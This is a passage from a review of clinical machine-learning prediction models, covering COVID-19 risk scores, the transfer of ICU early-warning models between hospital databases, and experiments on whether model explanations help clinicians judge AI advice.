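The Wang clinical model supports the same conclusion on a larger scale, although it uses the patient's history of high blood pressure and heart disease as well as age. It includes no blood test or measurement of how ill the patient was, yet it came second among the eight models in the international study and tied for first in intensive care. De Jong and colleagues could test it in 24 of the 27 groups, more than any other model, because nearly every hospital records these three facts.

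Developers should therefore have to show that a model needing six laboratory results predicts death better than age alone, but most did not report this comparison. Age is still a limited guide to treatment. It ranks patients poorly when all of them are old, and it doesn't change when a patient gets worse overnight. When beds are short, it also has the same weakness as every other model of death, because the patients most likely to die are not necessarily those who would benefit most from intensive care, as de Jong and colleagues point out. To identify the patients who would benefit most, a model would have to predict each patient's risk both with and without intensive care.

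### The C-19 index and the cost of secrecy

DeCaprio and colleagues designed the C-19 index early in 2020 to find members of the American public who were likely to need hospital care if they caught COVID-19. Hardly any data on the disease existed yet, so they used earlier admissions for pneumonia and similar illnesses as a substitute. They trained the index on records of 1.5 million people and tested it on about 370,000 others from the same source.

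An early update of the review by Wynants and colleagues lists three versions. The simplest used age, sex, previous hospital admissions and 11 groups of diagnoses, and had an AUROC of 0.73. The two larger versions used gradient boosting with at least 500 features, and both had an AUROC of 0.81. One used age and medical history. The other also used social circumstances, but its developers did not disclose its features.

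The comparison can't show how much boosting contributed to the rise from 0.73 to 0.81, because the larger versions also had far more information. The undisclosed features brought no visible gain over the second version. All three figures measure how well the versions predicted other lung disease, not COVID-19. The reviewers rated all three versions at high risk of bias.

Outside researchers could test the simple version but not the full boosted version, because they didn't know which inputs it needed. The QCovid models predict hospital admission and death from COVID-19 in the British public. An external test showed that they underestimated the risk for people in the greatest danger, and recalibration corrected the error.

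## Experiments in moving intensive care models between hospitals

The large COVID-19 comparisons tested many finished models on the same patients. Intensive care researchers more often use one method to train a separate model on each hospital's data, then test each model on data from all the other hospitals. A single team can do this on its own computers because several hospitals have released detailed anonymised records.

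Tests in a second hospital used to be rare. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 355 studies from before the end of April 2022 that used machine learning to predict deterioration in ICU patients. Only 39 included an external validation. In those, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.32 to a gain of 0.14. The average mostly reflects models developed or tested on American data, which 37 of the 39 studies used. Of the 39, 31 used either a MIMIC database from Boston or eICU, which covers more than 200 American hospitals.

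### A common task on the Bern data

Studies that define an outcome differently can't be compared, even if they use the same patients. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines six standard tasks on the public Bern dataset and provides the code that turns the raw records into inputs and outcomes. In two tasks, a model predicts once, 24 hours after admission, either whether the patient will die in the unit or which diagnostic group the patient belongs to. In the other four, it repeatedly predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours, respiratory failure within 12 hours, urine output over the next two hours, or the remaining length of stay.

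Circulatory failure has almost the same definition as in the original study. Respiratory failure means that the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, is below 300 mmHg. About 38% of time points are positive for respiratory failure, compared with 4% for circulatory failure.

The table shows the AUPRC for three of the tasks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a neural network that reads a record one step at a time, and the transformer is a network that compares all the steps with one another.

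| Model | Circulatory failure | Respiratory failure | Death in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.305 | 0.530 | 0.581 |
| LightGBM, latest values only | 0.389 | 0.585 | 0.546 |
| LightGBM, with summaries of the past | 0.388 | 0.604 | 0.626 |
| GRU | 0.368 | 0.592 | 0.603 |
| Transformer | 0.352 | 0.594 | 0.610 |

Boosted trees that received only the latest values predicted circulatory failure better than networks that received the whole history. Adding summaries of the past didn't improve the trees. Such summaries did help in the original study, probably because they described the last few hours, whereas the benchmark's minimum, maximum and average cover the entire stay.

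Yèche and colleagues also tested giving extra weight to the rarer outcome, as circEWS seems to do. The extra weight lowered LightGBM's AUPRC for circulatory failure by 0.042. Their scores are not comparable with those of circEWS because they had to split the patients at random instead of testing on later ones, and circEWS also used a shorter warning period.

### How a transfer experiment works

Moving a model between hospitals requires the same variables in each one, so researchers first harmonise the databases. They find the local code for each variable, convert the units, remove impossible values, and put all the records on a common time grid. They then use the same program to calculate the outcome in every database.

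In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), most of them from Zurich and Bern, combined records from more than 600,000 intensive care stays in the United States, Europe and China. Drug records were the hardest to combine, because hospitals use different products and record doses differently. They grouped the drugs by purpose and included the rates at which staff gave the most important ones.

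The researchers next split the patients in each database into a training set and a test set, train a model on each training set, and apply every model to every test set. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Mortality in Elderly Patients* (2020) is a small example that covers older people with several failing organs. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death.

| Test patients | Trained on MIMIC-III | Trained on eICU | Trained on both |
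|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| eICU | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| A Chinese hospital | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The MIMIC-III model's score fell by 0.029 when it was tested on eICU patients. The model trained on eICU reached only 0.849 on its own test patients, so 0.017 of that drop arose because the eICU patients were harder to rank. The remaining 0.012 came from using a model trained elsewhere. Most external validations can't separate these two effects because they have no locally trained model for comparison.

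A model's AUROC can also stay stable while its alarms change greatly. In the Chinese hospital, the three models had similar AUROCs but predicted 73%, 63% and 88% of the deaths. A hospital would need to choose a new threshold before using any of them.

### Circulatory failure in seven databases

Burger and colleagues predicted circulatory failure eight hours ahead, as in the original Bern study. For each database, they compared a model trained on local patients with one trained on all the other databases together. The table gives the AUROCs.

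| Test patients | LightGBM, local | LightGBM, other databases | GRU, local | GRU, other databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| United States (eICU) | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.937 |
| Bern (HiRID) | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Amsterdam | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.965 |
| Salzburg | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.889 |
| Zhejiang, children | 0.968 | 0.875 | 0.960 | 0.876 |
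| Zigong, infections | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.871 |

In the five American and European databases, LightGBM's score fell by 0.008 to 0.028 when it had no local training data. circEWS beat its three-variable baseline tree by only 0.057, so the largest drop, in Salzburg, was about half that advantage.

Performance dropped more on the two Chinese databases. One covers a children's hospital, where the average age is under one year, and the other covers only patients with a suspected infection. A model for general adult units should not be expected to work in either, and the results give little information about how a model would perform in an ordinary Chinese ICU.

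With a model trained on pooled data, a hospital does not have to guess which other hospital it resembles. When Burger and colleagues trained on one database at a time, the model from Salzburg did best in Bern, with an AUROC of 0.907. The pooled model reached 0.915. For all five American and European databases, the best pooled model did at least as well as the best single-source model, although Burger and colleagues identified the best single source only by looking at the test results. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) had already found something similar within eICU. One model trained across hospitals did well even compared with models retrained for each hospital.

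Adding other hospitals' data to plentiful local data helped much less. LightGBM's AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.928 in Bern and fell from 0.956 to 0.951 in Boston. For the Zhejiang children, it fell from 0.968 to 0.921, perhaps because adult patients heavily outnumbered them in training.

LightGBM also outperformed the GRU in most hospitals that had contributed no training data. It was better in four databases and worse in Amsterdam, and the two were practically tied in Salzburg and Zhejiang. The networks still trailed boosted trees overall, but by less than in earlier work.

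### Respiratory failure, kidney injury, death and sepsis

Burger and colleagues repeated the experiment for respiratory failure within 24 hours, kidney injury within 48 hours, and death within 24 hours. The definitions of respiratory and kidney failure draw on warning systems that the same Zurich and Bern group developed after its work on the circulation. Each cell gives LightGBM's AUROC with local training, then with training on the other databases.

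| Test patients | Respiratory failure | Kidney injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 0.811 → 0.780 | 0.898 → 0.880 | 0.973 → 0.956 |
| United States (eICU) | 0.836 → 0.804 | 0.856 → 0.822 | 0.958 → 0.922 |
| Bern (HiRID) | 0.781 → 0.757 | 0.937 → 0.932 | 0.945 → 0.928 |
| Amsterdam | 0.820 → 0.781 | 0.956 → 0.962 | 0.959 → 0.913 |
| Salzburg | 0.814 → 0.790 | 0.908 → 0.900 | 0.888 → 0.844 |
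| Zhejiang, children | 0.685 → 0.681 | 0.789 → 0.685 | 0.903 → 0.796 |

Respiratory failure was harder to predict everywhere, and performance on it fell by 0.024 to 0.039 in the five adult databases. The GRU transferred slightly better than LightGBM to Bern (0.759) and clearly better to Amsterdam (0.792).

Models predicting kidney injury transferred best. In Amsterdam, the model trained elsewhere did slightly better than the local one. Burger and colleagues noticed that these models transferred especially well between Bern, Amsterdam and Salzburg, whose data they had extracted every five minutes instead of every hour, and suggested that the time resolution matters. Their results leave room for doubt, because the best single training dataset for both Bern and Amsterdam was MIMIC-IV, which is hourly.

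Predictions of death lost more performance than predictions of circulatory failure in every database, even though every hospital defines death in the same way. One possible reason is that some deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, and hospitals make that decision differently. However, Rockenschaub and colleagues found no difference between death and other outcomes in how much performance changed (p = 0.742).

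In Zigong, the AUROC for death fell from 0.922 to 0.724, but the local figure is not very reliable because the database has only 2,583 stays and other methods trained on the same patients scored as low as 0.687.

The evidence for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, comes from neural networks. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) trained models on each of five databases and tested them on the other four. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) compared the prediction of sepsis, death and kidney injury. Sepsis was the hardest to predict even when models were tested on data from the same source they were trained on, with an AUROC ranging from 0.741 in eICU to 0.816 in MIMIC. Models trained on these two American databases tended to transfer better than the others, especially between the two.

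Networks trained on pooled data usually performed as well as those trained on the best single source, with some exceptions for kidney injury. But the pooled models often overestimated risk in the new hospital, so their calibration worsened more than their ranking of patients, as in the COVID-19 comparisons.

Absolute scores are hard to compare across studies. For kidney injury in the Bern data, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* reports a local AUROC of 0.826, while Burger and colleagues report 0.937. Most of that gap probably comes from how each study set up the task, since changing the method rarely makes such a large difference on the same patients.

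### Differences that recalibration can repair

Hospitals differ in how often the outcome occurs. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien and colleagues applied one definition of circulatory failure to nine databases. Failure occurred within eight hours of 17.8% of usable time points in eICU, 5.2% in Bern, 3.9% in Salzburg and 1.2% among the Zhejiang children.

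If a model is well calibrated in eICU and Salzburg differs only in how often failure occurs, the Salzburg hospital should subtract 1.67 from every predicted log-odds. This is the difference between the log-odds of eICU's 17.8% failure rate (−1.53) and Salzburg's 3.9% (−3.20). A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 16%. The hospital needs only enough local patients to estimate its own failure rate.

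Moser (2022) notes that the standard severity scores for intensive care may lose validity over time and transfer poorly to other health systems, even after recalibration.

Some differences in case mix also can't be corrected by shifting the predicted risk. The typical level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was a little over half as high in the Zhejiang children as in the adult databases. Healthy children have less muscle than adults, so they produce less creatinine. A decision tree that splits at an adult limit puts most children on the healthy side, including some whose kidneys are failing, and recalibration can't separate them. The model has to be retrained to learn new limits.

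Measurements from different devices or in different units of measurement must be converted before the model runs, as with the LDH results from New Delhi. Retraining would also adapt the model's limits to the new scale, but conversion needs far less data and no patient outcomes. Recalibrating the final risk would be a poor substitute because it applies the same correction to every patient, whether or not LDH affected the prediction.

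### Differences that require retraining or defeat it

Hospitals differ widely in how often they measure lactate. About 97% of patients in the Salzburg database had a lactate result that Londschien and colleagues could use as a prediction target, compared with 84% in Bern and 19% in eICU. For circulatory failure, which requires a recent lactate value, each usable patient supplied about 57 hourly time points in Salzburg but only 10 in eICU. The average length of stay was about the same in both databases, so it can't explain this difference.

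A missing lactate result is unusual in Salzburg, while in eICU it probably means that nobody was worried about the patient's circulation. A model retrained on local data can learn what a missing result means there, but a recalibrated model still uses the pattern it learned from the original data.

Retraining can't help the four fifths of eICU patients who have no usable lactate result. The data don't show whether their circulation failed, so a hospital can't train a model on them or check its predictions for them. The outcome is known only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, which may partly explain the high frequency of failure in eICU.

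Changing how often monitors store data has a less predictable effect. When Yèche and colleagues reduced the Bern data from one value every five minutes to one per hour, the GRU lost most of its lead over a similar network, the LSTM. A hospital that stores data less often, as in the Boston test of circEWS-lite, should retrain the model with features that suit its data, but the model may still perform worse than it would at a hospital with more frequent records.

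Treatment habits can change both a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care* (2023) warns that its label for acute respiratory failure may depend on local practice, such as whether staff put a patient on a ventilator. If one hospital ventilates earlier than another, two patients with the same lung function can be labeled differently. Retraining on local data teaches the model to predict the local decision, which may be useful for planning staff and equipment but isn't the same as predicting respiratory failure.

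A similar problem probably explains the many false alarms after brain or nerve surgery in Bern, where the definition of circulatory failure counts the drugs that doctors use to keep these patients' blood pressure high. More training data with the same definition would reproduce the mistake, so the hospital would have to change the definition.

Researchers sometimes have to change the definition of an outcome to include a hospital. The children's and Zigong databases contain very few values of mean arterial pressure, so Londschien and colleagues allowed a time point to count as negative without one. They made a similar exception for urine output, which three of the databases record only occasionally. Poor performance in these databases therefore has at least two possible causes, the different patients and the different outcome definition, and researchers cannot tell which is responsible by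 recalibrating or retraining the model.

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved interpretable models that predict death, length of stay and readmission between Dresden and MIMIC-IV. They used the models' interpretability to distinguish features whose effect was consistent in both hospitals from those that reflected how one hospital collected its data. This is a more modest use of interpretability than proving that a model is reliable, and it was possible only because they had data from both hospitals.

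Bohlen and colleagues also found that models of low and medium complexity transferred significantly better than complex ones and needed much less local data. This seems to conflict with the strong results for boosted trees, but Bohlen and colleagues used two sources, whereas Burger and colleagues trained on many hospitals at once. A complex model trained in one hospital has more opportunity to learn practices specific to that hospital, and these are less useful during training when the data come from many hospitals.

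### Training boosted trees to ignore local habits

If pooling helps because it dilutes local habits, a method that penalises them directly might help more. Londschien and colleagues tried this with anchor boosting, a modified version of LightGBM. When predicting a number, such as creatinine, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{databases}} \left[\text{sum of squared errors} + (\gamma - 1)\, n\, \bar{r}^{\,2}\right]$$

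Here n is the number of time points in a database and r̄ is the average residual there. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to XGBoost's penalty for adding a leaf, which is also written γ. When γ is 1, the method is ordinary boosting. A larger γ penalizes a model more for predicting too high on average in one hospital and too low in another, even if the errors cancel out overall.

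In an invented example, two hospitals have 1,000 time points each, and their average residuals are +0.1 and −0.1. If γ is 4, the penalty is 3 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 30, for each hospital. Training therefore favors a model without these average errors if its total squared error is less than 60 higher. Such a model is meant to rely less on relationships that vary with local policy, such as which patients receive a drug, and more on stable ones, such as the drug's effect on blood pressure.

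The gains were small and uneven. The error in predicting creatinine a day ahead fell by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% among the Zhejiang children. For circulatory failure, the penalty helped in some databases, often the most unusual ones. Londschien and colleagues argue that even a 1% gain can be valuable. In the older Boston records, matching the improved model would have taken about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one.

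Choosing γ is difficult without data from the new hospital. The usual method is to leave out one training database at a time and see which value works best on it. This typically selected values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unusual hospitals. Linear models have a mathematical guarantee about the worst case, but boosted trees have almost none. Still, these results are better than those of many earlier methods for the same purpose, which rarely beat pooling the data.

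### How many local patients a hospital needs

A hospital with some data of its own can also adapt an outside model. For boosted trees, Londschien and colleagues kept every question in every tree and changed only the numbers in the leaves:

$$\text{new leaf value} = d \times \text{outside value} + (1 - d) \times \text{local value}$$

If a leaf adds 0.40 in the outside model, fitting it to the local patients alone would give 0.20, and d is 0.75, the new value is 0.35. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Refitting changes far more than the two numbers adjusted in recalibration, so it can change how patients rank by predicted risk. It needs less data than full retraining because the trees already exist. But it can't replace an unsuitable split threshold, such as an adult creatinine level in a children's unit.

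To see when each approach works best, the researchers drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each hospital, up to the full training set, and repeated the draw 20 times. The unchanged outside model worked best with very few local patients, and refitting it worked best with somewhat more. With many local patients, a new model trained only on them worked best, and the outside data no longer helped.

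They also calculated how many local patients a new model needed to match the outside one. It needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 for Bern, Amsterdam, eICU and the two Boston databases, depending on the task. Bern admits about that many people in three months to a little over two years. The outside data stopped being useful at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. A new model needed fewer local patients in Salzburg, so Salzburg's data seem to differ more from the rest. For lactate and creatinine in the Zhejiang children, about 100 local patients were enough.

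These ranges are wide, but they help a small unit decide whether to train its own model. A hospital with 300 suitable adult records would usually do better to start with a model from elsewhere, though a children's hospital with the same number might do better to train its own.

Neural networks need adaptation too. Burger and colleagues trained a GRU on every database except HiRID, then fine-tuned it on growing numbers of Bern patients. For circulatory failure and death, the fine-tuned network did better than a GRU trained from scratch, even with tens of thousands of local admissions. It also matched or beat a LightGBM model trained only in Bern. They suggested that networks might be the better choice when a lot of outside data is available. But the network had learned from several hundred thousand outside stays and LightGBM had not, so a comparison with refitted boosted trees would have been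 fairer.

### Foundation models for intensive care

A foundation model is a large model that researchers first train on broad data, usually without labelled outcomes, and later adapt to many tasks. With intensive care records, they might first train it to predict missing or future measurements. It could then learn from the many patients whose lactate nobody measured, even though their circulatory outcome is unknown.

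*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) tested this approach for predicting death. A network pretrained on two databases and fine-tuned on a third did better than networks trained from scratch on up to 10,000 local samples. Adjusting only the last layer worked about as well as adjusting the whole network, which suggests that what the earlier layers had learned was also useful for the third database. In one test, the network was pretrained on eICU and MIMIC-IV and fine-tuned on MIMIC-III. This was easier than moving to a new hospital, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital.

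Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, fine-tuned another model for 18 tasks and tested it on eICU, HiRID and a third dataset. They report that a small amount of fine-tuning improved results substantially. Without fine-tuning, the model in *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) transferred poorly between health systems when predicting admission to intensive care and mechanical ventilation, which both depend on staff decisions. Fine-tuning improved its results substantially, even though nearly half of the test patients from the pandemic looked unusual compared with the original data.

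How well a foundation model transfers also depends on which patients' records it was pretrained on. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) compared models pretrained on data from Stanford, a children's hospital and MIMIC-IV, with locally trained boosted trees as the baseline. The Stanford model transferred better to MIMIC-IV than the children's hospital model did, and better to the children's hospital than the MIMIC-IV model did.

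The largest of these models is ICareFM, which the Zurich and Bern group describe in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on 650,000 stays, with over a billion measurements, from the United States, Europe and China. It learned to predict the time until events that a program can find in the records, so nobody had to label them by hand. They report that it consistently did better than conventional machine learning and other recent foundation models, including in hospitals whose data it was not trained on and on tasks for which it had received no examples.

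Without local data, ICareFM performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients, and anchor boosting matched a model trained on a similar number. A foundation model may therefore have little advantage over well-trained boosted trees for predicting a single familiar outcome. Its strength is that it can predict many outcomes. Adding more outside data would also bring diminishing returns, since ICareFM's developers found that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

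### Tests of circEWS and its successors

No published study appears to have tested circEWS or circEWS-lite in another hospital since the original test on MIMIC-III. The later multi-hospital studies use the same outcome, and Londschien and colleagues chose their inputs from the original list of the 20 most important variables. But these studies used newly trained models, so their results show that the method and the variables transfer reasonably well but don't show whether the original system does.

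ICareFM is the closest thing to a successor that has been tested on data from a hospital outside the public databases. According to CAIM's (2026) summary of a talk in Vienna, Moritz Fuchs and colleagues evaluated it on seven prediction tasks with records from Robert Bosch Hospital in Stuttgart. After adaptation in stages, ICareFM did better there than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. In the study by Londschien and colleagues, outside data stopped helping boosted trees at a number of local stays well below that.

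The result is promising, but it applies to the adapted model, so it doesn't show that a hospital could install ICareFM unchanged. Fuchs is one of ICareFM's developers, and a test by a group that had no part in building it would be stronger evidence. Other hospitals can't yet easily repeat the work because the group's combined dataset was still awaiting release when the full preprint appeared in April 2026.

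## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians

A model used in a new hospital will make mistakes that nobody has measured there yet. Many developers expect explanations to limit the damage, arguing that a doctor who sees why a model predicts danger can act on the good predictions and reject the bad ones. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe this as letting doctors "debug" the advice. The Bern group called circEWS interpretable but tested it only on past records, so the results don't show whether doctors would use its explanations this way.

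An explanation might change how much doctors trust a model, how far they follow its advice, how often their decisions are right, and whether they notice that the model is faulty, and each effect needs its own test. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that trust only partly determines reliance. They call reliance appropriate when people follow the model where it is more accurate than they are and ignore it where it is less accurate, so more trust is a benefit only if the model's accuracy justifies it.

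### Trust and the weight of advice

To measure reliance, researchers often ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor first gives a patient a 60% chance of survival, sees advice of 30% and settles on 50%, the estimate has moved a third of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.33. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor accepted it fully.

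Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used this measure in a simulated COVID-19 triage exercise. At a university hospital in Vienna, 32 doctors estimated the survival of 59 patients from real records. They then saw a survival estimate from what they believed was one of two AI systems. Both systems gave the same estimate, but one also showed a chart of influential factors. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it (p = 0.115). Months later, the doctors remembered trusting the system with the chart more, rating their trust at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other system.

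The values in the chart were random, and some of the factors were fictional. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors are persuaded by something that looks like an explanation, and can't show whether a true one would inform them. The chart raised doctors' trust without justification and did not change their behaviour.

Intensive care doctors were influenced by an AI's recommended dose about as much with an explanation as without one. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' (2023) *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis described on a computer. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI dose, and some with an AI dose and the features most important to it. The AI dose alone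 shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the explained dose by 85. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced doctors, not how accurate their prescriptions were.

By contrast, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that advice influenced healthcare providers more when the system explained it. Their participants included nurses and healthcare assistants as well as doctors. The doctors in Vienna and in the dosing experiment were judging cases in their own specialty, so they may have felt less need for explanations.

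Reviews also report mixed results for trust. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites four studies in which explanations increased trust or related attitudes, three in which they decreased them and three in which they had no effect. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, the explanation accompanied incorrect advice, which is when trust should fall. Averaging the results over all cases would hide this useful response.

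### What clinicians make of SHAP plots

Clinicians often like SHAP plots. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, although one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Another was pleased that the model's top factor, a blood marker of heart strain, matched their own first guess. Agreement with a clinician's guess is a weak test of a model, as the SHAP ranking for circEWS showed.

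Doctors who accept an explanation because it matches their expectations may also reject a correct one that doesn't. Some doctors in the dosing experiment complained that the listed features were not physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that if a model's advantage is that it finds patterns doctors miss, doctors may find its explanations least convincing in the cases where it could help them most.

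The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers split the results by format, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, so much of the preference was probably for text.

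Ratings of explanations also don't reliably predict behaviour. In the dosing experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. In a much smaller study by Nicolson and colleagues, people who called the explanations helpful did tend to improve when they had them (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). But the researchers asked about helpfulness only after the exercise, and nothing they had recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.

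Some developers publish SHAP plots without testing them on anyone. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, for example, uses SHAP to explain XGBoost and LightGBM models and acknowledges that its authors did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the output.

### Decisions with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether explanations expose a faulty model, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that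 the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline accuracy 73.0%) | – | – |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss of 11.3 points.

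The explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician had to notice this, realise that it had nothing to do with the diagnosis and then discount the prediction, and few seem to have done all three.

### Doctors who rejected bad advice

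Other experiments reflect better on doctors' judgement, though not necessarily on explanations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For two of the six, the researchers made the AI's recommended dose dangerously high or low. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

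Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. Doctors can recognize an extreme dose without an explanation, and eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations contributed little. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to confirm that difference.

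Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used less obvious errors, giving 228 American critical care doctors imperfect advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, though always following the advice would have been right in only 31.8% of decisions. Doctors who received a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think weak recommendations prompted doctors to reconsider the case, so giving doctors more material to interpret may not be the best way to encourage independent thought.

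### Bare predictions against explained ones

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, nine sonographers and one trainee doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When they also saw explanations that compared each image with similar training images, the error was 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and some participants did worse with the explanations. The explanations made participants more confident but did not make them trust the model more. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have improved most by copying its predictions.

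In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin diseases. The doctors saw either a prediction alone or a prediction with a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, according to a news report on the study, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Written explanations also made the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

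Xu and colleagues' description of the doctors as resilient to wrong advice deserves some caution, because doctors who are right only about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. Both the doctors and the members of the public in the study did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may therefore be a simpler safeguard than explaining the advice.

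One recent trial seems to contradict these results. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' (2026) *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). However, asking the model to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its own diagnoses from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the advice was equally accurate in every format, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although this also removed many informative cases.

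Their figures give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step explanations help doctors correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4% of cases and the standard answer in 30.6%. When radiologists were given a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its top suggestion in 80% of such cases.

### Why the results differ

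*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* includes 13 studies of performance. Five found that explanations helped, six found that they had no effect and two found that they did harm. Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments.

| Experiment | Material | Was the advice ever wrong? | Did explanations improve on bare advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
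| Jabbour and colleagues | Written cases and X-rays | Yes, with a deliberately biased model | Not significantly |
| Laxar and colleagues | Real records | Not scored | No greater weight of advice |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Intensive care data | No agreed right answer | No greater shift in dose |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Ultrasound images | Yes, by 9.4 days on average | Not significantly |
| Xu and colleagues, doctors | Skin photographs | Yes, in about a fifth of cases | No |
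| Spitzer and colleagues | Scans and text | Yes, in a fifth to a quarter of cases | Yes, but not when the advice was equally accurate |

Whether explanations raise accuracy depends mostly on how often the advice is wrong. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that tells them nothing. For example, in Xu and colleagues' study of 623 members of the public, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right, compared with 8.6 for bare predictions. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points and bare predictions lowered it by 14.6. The AI was right for 10 of every 12 images, so explanations produced the larger overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8.

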